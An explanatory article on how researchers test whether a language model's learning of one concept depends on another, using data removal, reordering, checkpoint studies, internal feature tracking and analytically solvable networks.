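# Testing whether learning one concept depends on learning another: experiments that reorder or remove a language model's training data

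## What it means for one concept to be a prerequisite of another

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is in a stretch of text. It learns to do this by training on a large body of text, and it acquires some abilities earlier than others. For example, a model may choose correctly between "walk" and "walks" after a simple subject long before it can handle a pronoun that refers back across a clause. The order alone doesn't show whether the early abilities are building blocks of the later ones, though they may be. To test this, some researchers train a new model on text that lacks the sentences that teach one ability, or that holds those sentences back until late in training, and then test the other ability.

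A concept, or skill, is an ability that has its own test. "Concept A comes before concept B" can mean that a model learns A earlier, that learning A helps it learn B faster, or that it never learns B without A. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

### Training, checkpoints and tests

At the start of training, the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) have random values, so its predictions are random too. The training program takes a small batch of text and has the model assign a probability to every next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The lower the probability of the token that actually came next, the higher the penalty, called the loss. The program then calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, and changes them all slightly. This completes one step, and the program goes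 on to the next batch. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar, so anything it learns about reflexive pronouns comes from learning to predict the next token.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small models of this kind to study English grammar. Each model had 67 million parameters and was trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, with 32 sentences per step and 40 passes through the data. Two runs on the same text produce different models because the starting values and the order of the sentences are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and repeating a run with other seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

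A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Checkpoints let researchers test a model at many points in its training. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at 450 checkpoints over 400,000 steps. If a model learns two concepts between one checkpoint and the next, researchers will date both to the same checkpoint, even if the model learned one well before the other.

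Researchers mostly test a concept of grammar with minimal pairs, each made of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. Dai and colleagues give the pair "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The pronoun has to match "adults", but "Victoria" is closer to it, so a model that uses only the nearest noun will wrongly prefer "herself". The researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of each sentence, and the model is correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. With invented totals of −52.1 for the grammatical sentence and −53.4 for the other, the model would pass this pair, and the margin of 1.3 would make the grammatical sentence between three and four times as probable. The test covers hundreds of pairs, and guessing would get about 50% of them right.

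Most of the pairs in this literature come from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers 67 types of contrast. Its sentences are built from templates with a limited vocabulary, so, as Dai and colleagues point out, a BLiMP score measures performance on those templates, not how well a model handles the construction in general.

A model counts as having learned concept B when it reaches a set score on B's test, say 80%. The emergence time of B, T(B), is the first checkpoint at which that happens. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. If no checkpoint reaches the score before the training budget runs out, T(B) is infinite.

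### Three claims, stated with emergence times

The claims involve comparisons between different training runs, so the notation also includes the training data. T(B, full) is the emergence time of B when the model trains on all the data. T(B, no A) is its emergence time when researchers remove the sentences that contain A and retrain the model from scratch, which is called data ablation. T(B, no R) is its emergence time when they instead remove the same number of sentences at random and retrain.

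The random removal is a control, since training on a smaller corpus may slow all learning. Sentences that contain a given construction may also be longer than average or use rarer words, so Dai and colleagues match their control sentence by sentence. For each sentence in the group under study, they draw a random one of the same length and similar average word frequency. They also start each retrained model from the same initial values as the original and feed it the remaining sentences in the same order, so that the missing sentences are the only planned difference.

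Earlier emergence is the weakest claim. It requires only that T(A, full) < T(B, full), which ordinary training runs can establish. Jian and Manning found the same sequence in three runs with different seeds. The model learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps, then classes of verbs such as those of giving and of motion, and then, after step 1,000, relative clauses. They note that this order could come from how often each construction occurs in the text, and so cannot by itself support theories in which complex structures need simpler ones first.

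Facilitation means that a model learns B faster or better if it also learns A, but can learn B without A. When the comparison is between emergence times, T(B, no A) is later than T(B, no R) but still finite. When A affects how well the model learns B, the comparison is between final scores. Arrows in the skills graph of Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) also represent facilitation. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, they draw this graph from measurements of how much data a skill takes to learn.

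A is a strict prerequisite of B if a model never learns B without learning A. This requires T(B, no A) to be infinite and T(B, no R) to be finite. T(A, no A) must also be infinite, meaning that the model trained without A's sentences never learned A.

The order in which concepts emerge during an ordinary training run can show that A is not a strict prerequisite of B. If B emerges before A, the checkpoint at that point is a model with B but without A. A was therefore not strictly necessary for B, unless the test for A requires more than the part of A that B uses. If A emerges first, that order alone doesn't show that B requires A.

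### An example with invented numbers

Let A be the use of reflexive pronouns in simple sentences, as in "The boy hurt himself", and let B be their use across a relative clause, as in the sentence about the adults who left Victoria. Suppose training is limited to 100,000 steps, and in the ordinary run the model learns A at step 10,000 and B at step 40,000. The table shows how many steps the model takes to learn B under four treatments of the training data in three imaginary worlds. All figures here and in the table are invented.

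| | Full data | Random sentences removed | A's sentences removed | A's sentences held back until step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only emerges earlier | 40,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 41,000 |
| A facilitates B | 40,000 | 42,000 | 65,000 | 58,000 |
| A is a strict prerequisite of B | 40,000 | 42,000 | not by 100,000 | 80,000 |

The full-data column is the same in all three worlds. Someone who only watched checkpoints would see A at 10,000 and B at 40,000 in each world and could not tell the worlds apart.

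Removing A's sentences from the training data distinguishes three relationships between A and B. If A only emerges earlier than B, removing its sentences delays B by 2,000 steps, the same as removing random sentences. If A facilitates B, the removal delays B by 25,000 steps compared with training on the full data, which is 23,000 more than the random control. If A is a strict prerequisite, the model does not learn B within the training budget.

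The last column shows reordering, in which the model sees the same sentences in a different sequence. If A only emerges earlier than B, B appears at step 41,000, before the model has seen any of A's sentences. If A is a strict prerequisite, B appears only after the model has seen those sentences and learned A from them. That late recovery makes it less likely that B failed in the removal run for some unrelated reason. Reordering needs its own control, a run that delays the same number of random sentences.

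Real results will be less clear-cut. A difference of 2,000 steps may be no larger than the difference between two seeds. A model trained without A that hasn't learned B by step 100,000 might have learned it by step 150,000 in a longer run, which would mean that A only facilitates learning B. Every finding of a strict prerequisite is therefore relative to a training budget. Also, if the filter for A is broad enough to remove sentences that also contain B, the model will learn B less well because it has fewer examples of B, and the pattern will look just like dependence on A.

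### Removing A's data does not always remove A

An experimenter can remove sentences to keep a model from learning a concept, but the model can often learn it from the sentences that remain. This could plausibly happen in the example above, because the sentences that teach B also contain reflexive pronouns that match their subjects. A model might learn A from those sentences, perhaps at step 30,000, even with every simple example removed. B would then emerge at step 42,000, as in the top row of the table, but this would not show that B can be learned without A, because the model would have learned A first.

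The remedy is a manipulation check, which tests whether the intervention did what the experimenter intended. Here, that means running the test for A on the model that trained without A's data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *Under the Influence*. They wanted to know whether certain methods can trace a model's behaviour back to training examples, so they first needed behaviours that did come from particular examples. They used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, to find and remove every sentence with a given construction. Then they trained a second model on the remaining sentences and tested it on the construction.

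Filtering worked for negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that need a negation or something similar nearby. With 5.6 billion tokens of training text, the model trained on the full data scored 86% and the model trained on the filtered data scored 54%, close to guessing. Filtering did not work for quantifiers after "there" (one can say "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars"). With 130 million tokens, it only lowered the score from 97.1% to about 87.5%, and models trained on more filtered text also learned the construction. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples and that the construction is easy to learn anyway. An experiment that used this filtered corpus to test what depends on these quantifiers would therefore be studying models that had already learned them.

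The same experiments show that the check must also confirm that the full-data model learned A. For one constraint on the form of questions, that model scored only 58.7% at the largest budget and far below 50% at the smallest ones. If a model barely learns A even with all the data, removing A's data cannot reveal much about which other concepts depend on A.

Facts were harder to remove than grammar. For each fact that the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for rarer entities also the sentences that mentioned only one. Among 601 facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. The filtered model lost 52 of the roughly 113 facts that the full model knew, so more than half survived the removal of the sentences that seemed to state them. It also answered some questions correctly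 that the full model had missed. With "Warsaw" largely gone from the text, the model was less likely to give it as the capital of other countries, and could correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Removing data can therefore change a test score without changing the knowledge being tested.

Leaky filters explain part of this, and indirect evidence explains the rest. Direct evidence for a construction consists of training sentences that contain it, while indirect evidence consists of sentences that lack it but still help the model learn it. Dai and colleagues give "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence for reflexives across a relative clause. The sentence has no relative clause, but it has a plural subject, a reflexive that matches the subject, and a singular name between them. A filter for the full construction would leave it in the corpus.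 Sindlinger and colleagues concede that if a model assembles a property from many partial cues, no filter isolates that property completely. They chose constructions that plausibly depend on specific examples, so filtering probably succeeded more often in their study than it would for constructions in general.

If the model still learns A after the chosen sentences are removed, the experiment can't show whether learning B depends on learning A. It can still show whether the model needs those particular sentences to learn B. If the model learns B as well as it does after random removal, it doesn't need them. If it learns B less well, something in them other than what they teach about A helped it learn B.

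Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and block A inside the model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Such models develop components that link each word to its grammatical neighbours, such as an adjective to its noun. The researchers added a penalty to the loss whenever the model attended strongly to those neighbours. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, the links did not form, and the jump in BLiMP scores that normally follows them did not happen either. This method avoids the problem of leftover evidence. However, the penalty was still on while the model was learning grammar, so it may have obstructed the grammatical computation directly, which is hard to distinguish from removing a prerequisite. Also, the penalty blocked an internal structure, which is not quite a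 concept with a test.

### More than one route to B

Even if the check confirms that the model has not learned A, and B emerges on time, A may still play a part in learning B when A is available. B may need either A or some other concept C, in which case the model can learn B through whichever one remains when the other is removed. Removing only A or only C would then give the result in the top row of the table, with B emerging at about 42,000 steps. B would fail to emerge only if both were removed.

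By the definition, neither A nor C is a strict prerequisite in this case. That is correct, but B may still depend on having at least one of them. To test for this, researchers have to remove concepts together, and the number of combinations grows fast. The 15 grammatical phenomena that Dai and colleagues study already make 105 pairs. A group of sentences can also be redundant, so that removing some of them has no measurable effect until the whole group is gone. Dai and colleagues list this among the things their method may miss.

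Models do seem to take alternative routes to an answer, even when the route looks obvious. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of a given book's author. A person would first recall the author and then the year. In some cases the researchers found a trace of the intermediate answer inside the model, but in others the model went from title to year with no readily detectable author in between. The author may have been present but undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model must first identify a book's author to give the author's birth year, just because the question has that form.

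### Why language is the hard case

A researcher who constructs a task, such as "put this verb into its -ing form, then capitalise it", knows which steps it consists of. Liu and colleagues build their composite tasks this way, but stress that the dependency is part of the task's design and may not exist in the model. The design still gives researchers an expected result to compare with what they observe.

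No one can write down the corresponding list for English. Linguists have proposed orders in which children acquire grammar, but the proposals contradict each other. *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development* (Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun, 2026) describes the disagreement. On the Growing Trees hypothesis, children begin with verb phrases and tense, then acquire structures such as "wh-" questions, and acquire embedded clauses last. On the Inward Growing Spine hypothesis, children acquire categories that serve conversation early and the lower parts of the sentence, including the verb phrase, later. Continuity theories hold that children have all the categories from birth, so there is no order among them to discover. Emergentists think an order exists but results from the input and from general limits on cognition, so different input might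 well produce a different order.

Marcheva-Nash and colleagues tested two of these orders. They gave a statistical learner 126,152 sentences of speech to children and released grammatical rules to it in stages, in one order or the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference analyses, the Growing order averaged 0.806, compared with 0.795 for the Inward order and 0.800 when all rules were available from the start. The Growing order's advantage was statistically significant across 72 settings, but it was small, and the researchers suspect that the Inward order did worse mainly because it introduced verb phrases so late. Their learner also received the rules ready-made and only had to estimate how probable each one was. A language model has to do much more, so the result is weak evidence about what depends on what inside one.

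Language models cannot easily settle this dispute. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, reported that models learn in an order consistent with the three stages of Growing Trees, one side of the dispute. But frequency could produce that order as easily as dependence could.

The order in which children learn is also not a reliable guide to the order in which models learn. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tests whether the order in which models learn words helps predict the age at which children learn them. Once the prediction accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness and word class, adding the models' order did not improve it by the criterion fixed in advance. This result concerns vocabulary, and grammar may behave differently, but it gives little reason to expect either order to be good evidence of the other.

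To fill this gap, some researchers have had a language model guess the dependencies. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for studying how models learn skills in succession, used a model to predict which skills are prerequisites of which and to rate the strength of each link from 1 to 5. The paper acknowledges errors, including a link that makes an English skill from the second developmental stage a prerequisite of a science skill from the first. Such a graph can suggest which pairs are worth an experiment, but it can't be used to judge the results, because its links are the claims that removing and reordering data would have to test.

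## What checkpoint studies show, and why order alone does not establish dependence

Several developers have published checkpoints of their language models, so researchers don't need to train their own models to study the order in which skills emerge. Liu and colleagues tested published checkpoints on 91 short tasks. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge in much the same order in every model, and that skills built from other skills emerge after their parts. They found good evidence for a shared order. A shared order doesn't show that later skills depend on earlier ones, because differences in frequency or difficulty, a common cause, or the scoring rule could each produce it.

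### The tasks and the order in which models learn them

Fifty-three of the tasks are simple, such as copying a random string, turning "run" into "running", translating "hello" into French or naming a country's capital. Some test arithmetic, logic or reading comprehension, and others come from a 1976 kit of psychological tests for people. The remaining 38 are composites that chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". Partly correct answers get no credit. Researchers have since reused the suite to test models that first trained on formal languages.

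The models come from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The paper's text lists nine models, but its main table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for Pythia. They set the threshold for emergence at a score of 80%.

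Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first. Switching between capitals and lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally harder tasks and composites. Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and compared each pair of models using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping two neighbouring tasks in an order of five, for example, gives a correlation of .9. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. It was lowest between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model.

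The agreement depends on how the researchers define emergence. They also tried a relative threshold, which counts a task as emerged once a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on it. The mean correlation was then .53 with the fraction set at 50% and .50 at 80%, and one pair of models had a correlation of only .08. Liu and colleagues suspect that weak models cause the lower agreement. A model whose best score on a task is 10% would pass the 80% threshold at 8%, when it still can't do the task.

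That is a reasonable objection to relative thresholds, but the fixed threshold has its own problem. If a model never learns a task, Liu and colleagues put that task in a tie for last place. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. Suppose two models both fail to learn those 12 tasks and learn the other 79 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still average .34. If they both failed to learn the same 30 tasks, it would average .69. Some of the reported agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are too hard to learn rather than the order in which models learn the rest. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would separate the two.

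Researchers had found regularities of this kind before, mostly in grammar. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, concluded that models learn syntax fairly robustly early in training, though subject-verb agreement remains less accurate in complex or infrequent sentences. In the same year, Evanson, Lakretz and King reported their three stages of grammar learning. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* tracked individual tokens in context instead of test scores, and measured how quickly models learn them and whether they later forget them. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that mathematical skills emerge in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though the training data is randomly ordered. They add to this earlier work a set of composites whose parts are known in advance.

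### Composites that emerge before their parts

Liu and colleagues report that composites emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one of its parts in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both in 3 cases, which they call strong inversions. They don't explain how 38 composites yield 76 cases.

This is much better than chance. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of 76 cases, and first equally often. However, "no earlier" includes ties, which are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. A composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts in favour of the hypothesis, even though the order is unknown.

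The 22 inversions are a problem for the claim that parts are strict prerequisites, at least as the tests measure them. All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. In the example for the simple task, the model has to give the first letter of the sentence "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it has to give the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore require more than the composite does, in which case these inversions don't rule out a dependence.

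In other composite tasks, the model can skip a part. One task is to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result, which is "n". A model can get this right without reversing anything by giving the last letter of "Afghanistan". Liu and colleagues warn about this kind of gap between how a task is designed and how a model solves it.

### Frequency and difficulty

A model might learn A before B because A is more common in the training text. Suppose that model *m* learns task *i* after T(*i*, *m*) = *c*(*m*) × *n*(*i*) / *f*(*i*) tokens, where *n*(*i*) is the number of examples the task takes to learn, *f*(*i*) is how often examples occur in the text, and *c*(*m*) is smaller for models that learn faster. Suppose also that *n* is 10,000 for both A and B, and that every billion tokens contain 1,000 examples of A and 50 of B. A model with *c* = 1 will learn A after 10 billion tokens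 and B after 200 billion. A model with *c* = 2 will take twice as long over each. Both models learn A first, though neither needs A to learn B.

Frequency can also explain why composites come after their parts. Every passage that gives practice in both parts gives practice in each, so such passages can't be more common than those that give practice in either part. If a composite takes as many examples to learn as its parts, it will emerge no earlier than they do, whether or not learning the parts helps. Liu and colleagues discuss a theory of this type, the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models learn discrete skills in whatever order reduces the total loss fastest. It usually treats the skills as independent.

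Difficulty can also produce a learning order without dependence. In the formula, a harder task has a larger *n*(*i*). Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and language models learn to predict a word from the one before it sooner than they learn to use longer sequences. Composites are harder than their parts almost by construction, because they involve more steps and more chances to make a mistake. Even linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, can learn skills in a fixed order when no skill depends on another.

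Difficulty is harder to rule out than frequency, which researchers can count. Liu and colleagues point out that definitions of simplicity are often vague, and that those for mathematical functions don't carry over to tasks. If the only evidence that a task is difficult is that models learn it late, then difficulty can't explain why they learn it late. Researchers can avoid having to define difficulty by removing A's data and comparing the result with the random control. If B is merely difficult or rare, it will emerge on the same schedule in both.

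### A common cause

A and B may both depend on a third ability, C, and not on each other. In Liu and colleagues' tests, C could be the ability to infer a rule from examples, because many of their prompts show the model a few worked examples and then a new input. A model that can't yet do this will fail to turn "run" into "running" on the test, even if it uses "running" correctly in ordinary text. Once it learns to, its scores on many tasks can rise, and the easier tasks will pass 80% before the composites. Judged by order alone, the composites will then seem to depend on the easier tasks.

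Another of their results is compatible with a common cause. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly. They then predicted each composite's whole learning curve from the curves of the tasks with the most similar activity. The predictions accounted for between 68% and 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose by .135, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1. The other composites therefore carried information that the simple tasks lacked. This may be because composites all need some general ability to chain steps together, which would be a common cause, or just because they share a stricter test.

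Removing training data could distinguish a common cause, C, from a dependence of B on A. If A and B both depend on C, but B does not depend on A, removing A's data will not delay B, while removing C's data will delay both. The experiment is difficult because a filter must find the data that teaches C. For example, no obvious category of sentences teaches a model to infer rules from examples.

### How the scoring rule delays composites

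Suppose a model succeeds on a composite exactly when it gets both parts right, and its mistakes on the two parts are independent. With 85% accuracy on each part, it will score .85 × .85, or about 72%, on the composite, so both parts will have passed the 80% threshold before the composite does. The composite will pass only when accuracy on each part reaches the square root of .8, about 89.4%.

The table shows how this affects emergence times in a hypothetical model whose accuracy on both parts rises by one percentage point per 10 billion tokens.

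| Billions of tokens | Each part | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 64% |
| 250 | 85% | 72% |
| 294 | 89.4% | 80% |
| 350 | 95% | 90% |

The composite emerges 94 billion tokens after its parts. During that time the model only becomes more reliable at each part, since it could combine them from the start. A composite with three parts would need 92.8% accuracy on each and would emerge at 328 billion tokens. If accuracy on each of two parts levelled off at 88%, accuracy on the composite would stay at 77% and the composite would never emerge.

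The size of the delay depends on whether the model's mistakes on the two parts are independent. If it fails both parts on the same words, perhaps because those words are rare, it will score 85% on the composite and there will be no delay. If it never fails both parts on the same word, it will score 70%. Researchers can check for the artefact by comparing the composite score with the share of items on which the model gets both parts right. If the two match at every checkpoint, the delay comes from the scoring. If the composite score is lower, the model probably still has to learn how to combine the parts.

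A fixed threshold can also affect the order of unrelated tasks. If accuracy on A rises early but slowly, and accuracy on B rises late but steeply, A may reach 50% first even though B reaches 80% first. Short tests add noise. Three of the logic tasks have 12 questions each, apparently with true-or-false answers, so a model needs 10 correct answers to pass 80%. A model that guesses will pass about 2% of the time, but over 20 independent attempts it has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. The actual chance is lower because successive checkpoints of the same model tend to give similar answers. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a model had to stay at 80% for three checkpoints in a row. The mean correlation was still .79, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain the shared order.

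### Why agreement between models does not settle the matter

A mean correlation of .81 is good evidence that the order is not an accident of one training run. But it does not establish that the order comes from the structure of the skills themselves. In the formula for emergence times, only *c*(*m*) varies between models, so any set of models that fits the formula will have a rank correlation of 1, even though no skill in any of them depends on another.

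This only requires the models to share the properties of the text that set *n*(*i*) and *f*(*i*), and they mostly do. They all learned to predict the next token from large corpora with a lot of web text, and capital letters are much more common than currency names in any such corpus. Liu and colleagues also gave all the models the same tasks with the same threshold, so the scoring rule would delay composites in all of them.

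The best comparison in the study is between two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal. Both have 7 billion parameters, but Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more computer code. The orders in which they learned the skills had a correlation of .87, which makes it less likely that the order depends on the exact proportions of the mixture. Frequency could still explain the order, because adding code may leave the relative frequencies of plurals, French words and capital cities much as they were. To rule that out, researchers would have to train models on text in which they deliberately varied how often examples of each skill appeared. If they made B's examples more common than A's and models still learned B second, frequency would explain the order poorly, though difficulty could still explain it.

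### Tracking features inside the model

Test scores show when a model can do something but not how. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine models' internal states at different checkpoints. At each word, the internal state is a long list of numbers, which researchers can approximate as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that is active on plural nouns. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used this approach to find when semantic concepts emerge, and reported clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

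Researchers who build a separate dictionary for each checkpoint cannot easily tell which feature in one corresponds to which feature in the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, a method that fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. It approximates the state at checkpoint *t* on text *x* as *b*(*t*) + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ(*t*), where *b*(*t*) is a constant for each checkpoint. The activity *f*ᵢ(*x*) of feature *i* is the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own vector *d*ᵢ(*t*). A penalty on active features pushes the length of this vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is not needed. The length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present, and Ge and colleagues plotted it over 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models.

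Most of the features that training produced began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the loss was already falling fast, and the model was mostly learning how often single words and pairs of words occur. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features help a model continue a repeated sequence. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already occurred, they become active at the next "Harry" and help predict "Potter".

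This sequence is a better candidate for a real dependence than anything in the task suite. Ge and colleagues note that it fits earlier research on the mechanism, which found that induction components use the output of components that attend to the previous token. The scoring artefact doesn't arise either, because feature strength isn't a pass mark on a test. But the mechanism shows how a model performs induction after learning it. The model might have learned induction another way if the previous-token components had never formed.

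More generally, complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the correlation between complexity and peak time was .31, so complexity accounts for a little under 10% of the variation in timing. Frequency, difficulty and common causes could still explain the order of features, just as they could for tasks.

Ge and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", and found that features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark phrases like "near the desk". They could destroy a checkpoint's performance on the task by switching off a few dozen features, and largely restore it by keeping only those features. This shows that the checkpoint uses the features, but not that the model needed the earlier ones to learn the later ones, since it had already learned both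 when the researchers switched anything off. To test that, they would have had to stop the earlier features from forming during training. The features that contributed most to the task also changed over time, so agreement relies on different features at different checkpoints.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found similar turnover in the features used for subject-verb agreement. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting a feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. One feature, active on plural nouns for people such as "students", had 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30%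 at 286 billion. Early in training, the model relied more on features that detect particular tokens, such as the letters "-ans". Features for broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, continued to develop long after accuracy had stopped rising.

An emergence time for "agreement" can therefore mark when the model passes the test using features that it later partly replaces. If a later concept relies on the broader features, the time when accuracy passed 80% is the wrong point of comparison. It is also unclear whether the broader features develop from the detectors for particular tokens or only replace them. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their gradient-based estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal effect, and that labelling features is partly subjective.

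### When the output lags behind the internal state

Output scores can also make a concept appear to be learned later than it was. The last step in a language model uses the readout, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's score by multiplying its internal state *h* by that token's row *w*. Both change during training, so the change in the score between two checkpoints is Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*. A score may rise because the internal state has improved, the readout has improved, or both.

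He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested the internal state and the readout separately by combining the state from one checkpoint with the readout from another. At step 1,000, a Pythia model given "The keys to the cabinet" wrongly scores "is" above "are". With the same internal state but the readout from the end of training, "are" scores higher. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal state, and found that the state contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's outputs reflected it. A probe shows that information is present, though the model may not be using it yet.

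The readout changes most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, or at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. This is within the period when agreement accuracy rises in the study by Bayazit and colleagues, but earlier than most of the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested, so the problem probably affects the dates measured for early grammar more than those for translation or arithmetic. It could even reverse the order in which two concepts appear to be learned. If their tests use different words, they also use different rows of the readout, so a model might encode A before B and still pass the test for B first.

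To test whether the readout controls the timing, He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. In the models with a faster readout, the outputs caught up with the internal state sooner, while the final loss hardly changed. The models had 31 million parameters and each was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But changing the readout's learning speed did change when an ability appeared in the outputs, even though every model read the same text in the same order.

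## Theory: two kinds of learner that look alike until data is removed

Some neural networks are simple enough for researchers to calculate what they will learn and when. Two of these calculations bear on whether early concepts are prerequisites for later ones. One is for a linear network that learns facts about animals and plants, and the other is for networks that learn staircase functions, which are sums of products where each product has one more factor than the last. Both kinds of network learn in stages, with long stretches of little progress between sudden improvements, and checkpoints of either would show a consistent order. But if the earlier stages were removed, the linear network would still learn the later ones just as soon, while the staircase networks would learn them much later.

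### A linear network and four living things

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that takes an item as input and predicts its properties. Their smallest dataset contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move and the plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network has two layers of weights and is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds.

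This dataset can be written as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each property and a column for each item. A singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of patterns, called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items with the properties that vary with it. Here, one mode represents the average over all four items, and the other three contrast the animals with the plants, the canary with the salmon, and the oak with the rose. Each mode's singular value, *s*, measures its strength.

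To get round numbers, suppose that the two animals share four properties, the two plants share four others, and each item still has one of its own. The animal-plant mode then has a singular value of 3 and the bird-fish mode a singular value of 1. The squared singular values are 9 for the average, 9 for animals against plants, and 1 for each of the two finer contrasts, which add up to 20, the number of ones in the table. The animal-plant contrast is stronger because eight shared properties distinguish animals from plants, while only flying and swimming distinguish the bird from the fish.

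### Why the network learns strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already derived how fast each mode grows. The signal for a mode passes through two weights, *a* into the middle layer and *b* out of it. Their product *u* = *ab* is the strength of the mode in the network, which starts near 0 and should end at *s*. Training reduces the squared error (*s* − *ab*)², so it changes *a* at a rate proportional to *b*(*s* − *ab*) and *b* at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *ab*). Each weight learns slowly while the other is small, because changing it then has little effect on the output. If the two weights start out equal, their product follows the equation

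τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *t* counts passes through the data and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *u* is small, so the learning curve has the shape of an S. While *u* is still far below *s*, the right-hand side is roughly 2*su*, which gives exponential growth at a rate proportional to *s*. To rise from a small value ε to within ε of *s*, a mode needs a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

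With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the animal-plant mode takes ln(3,000)/3 ≈ 2.7 and the bird-fish mode takes ln(1,000)/1 ≈ 6.9, about 2.6 times as long. The ratio would be exactly 3 without the logarithm, which is slightly smaller for the weaker mode. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned over time.

| Time | Animal or plant (*s* = 3) | Bird or fish (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
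| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

At time 2, the network can tell animals from plants but hardly distinguishes the canary from the salmon. Its output for "can fly" is about 0.52 for the canary (the correct value is 1) and 0.47 for the salmon (the correct value is 0). The salmon's output then falls to 0 as the bird-fish mode grows. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. From these checkpoints, an observer could reasonably conclude that the network forms a concept of an animal and then divides it into bird and fish.

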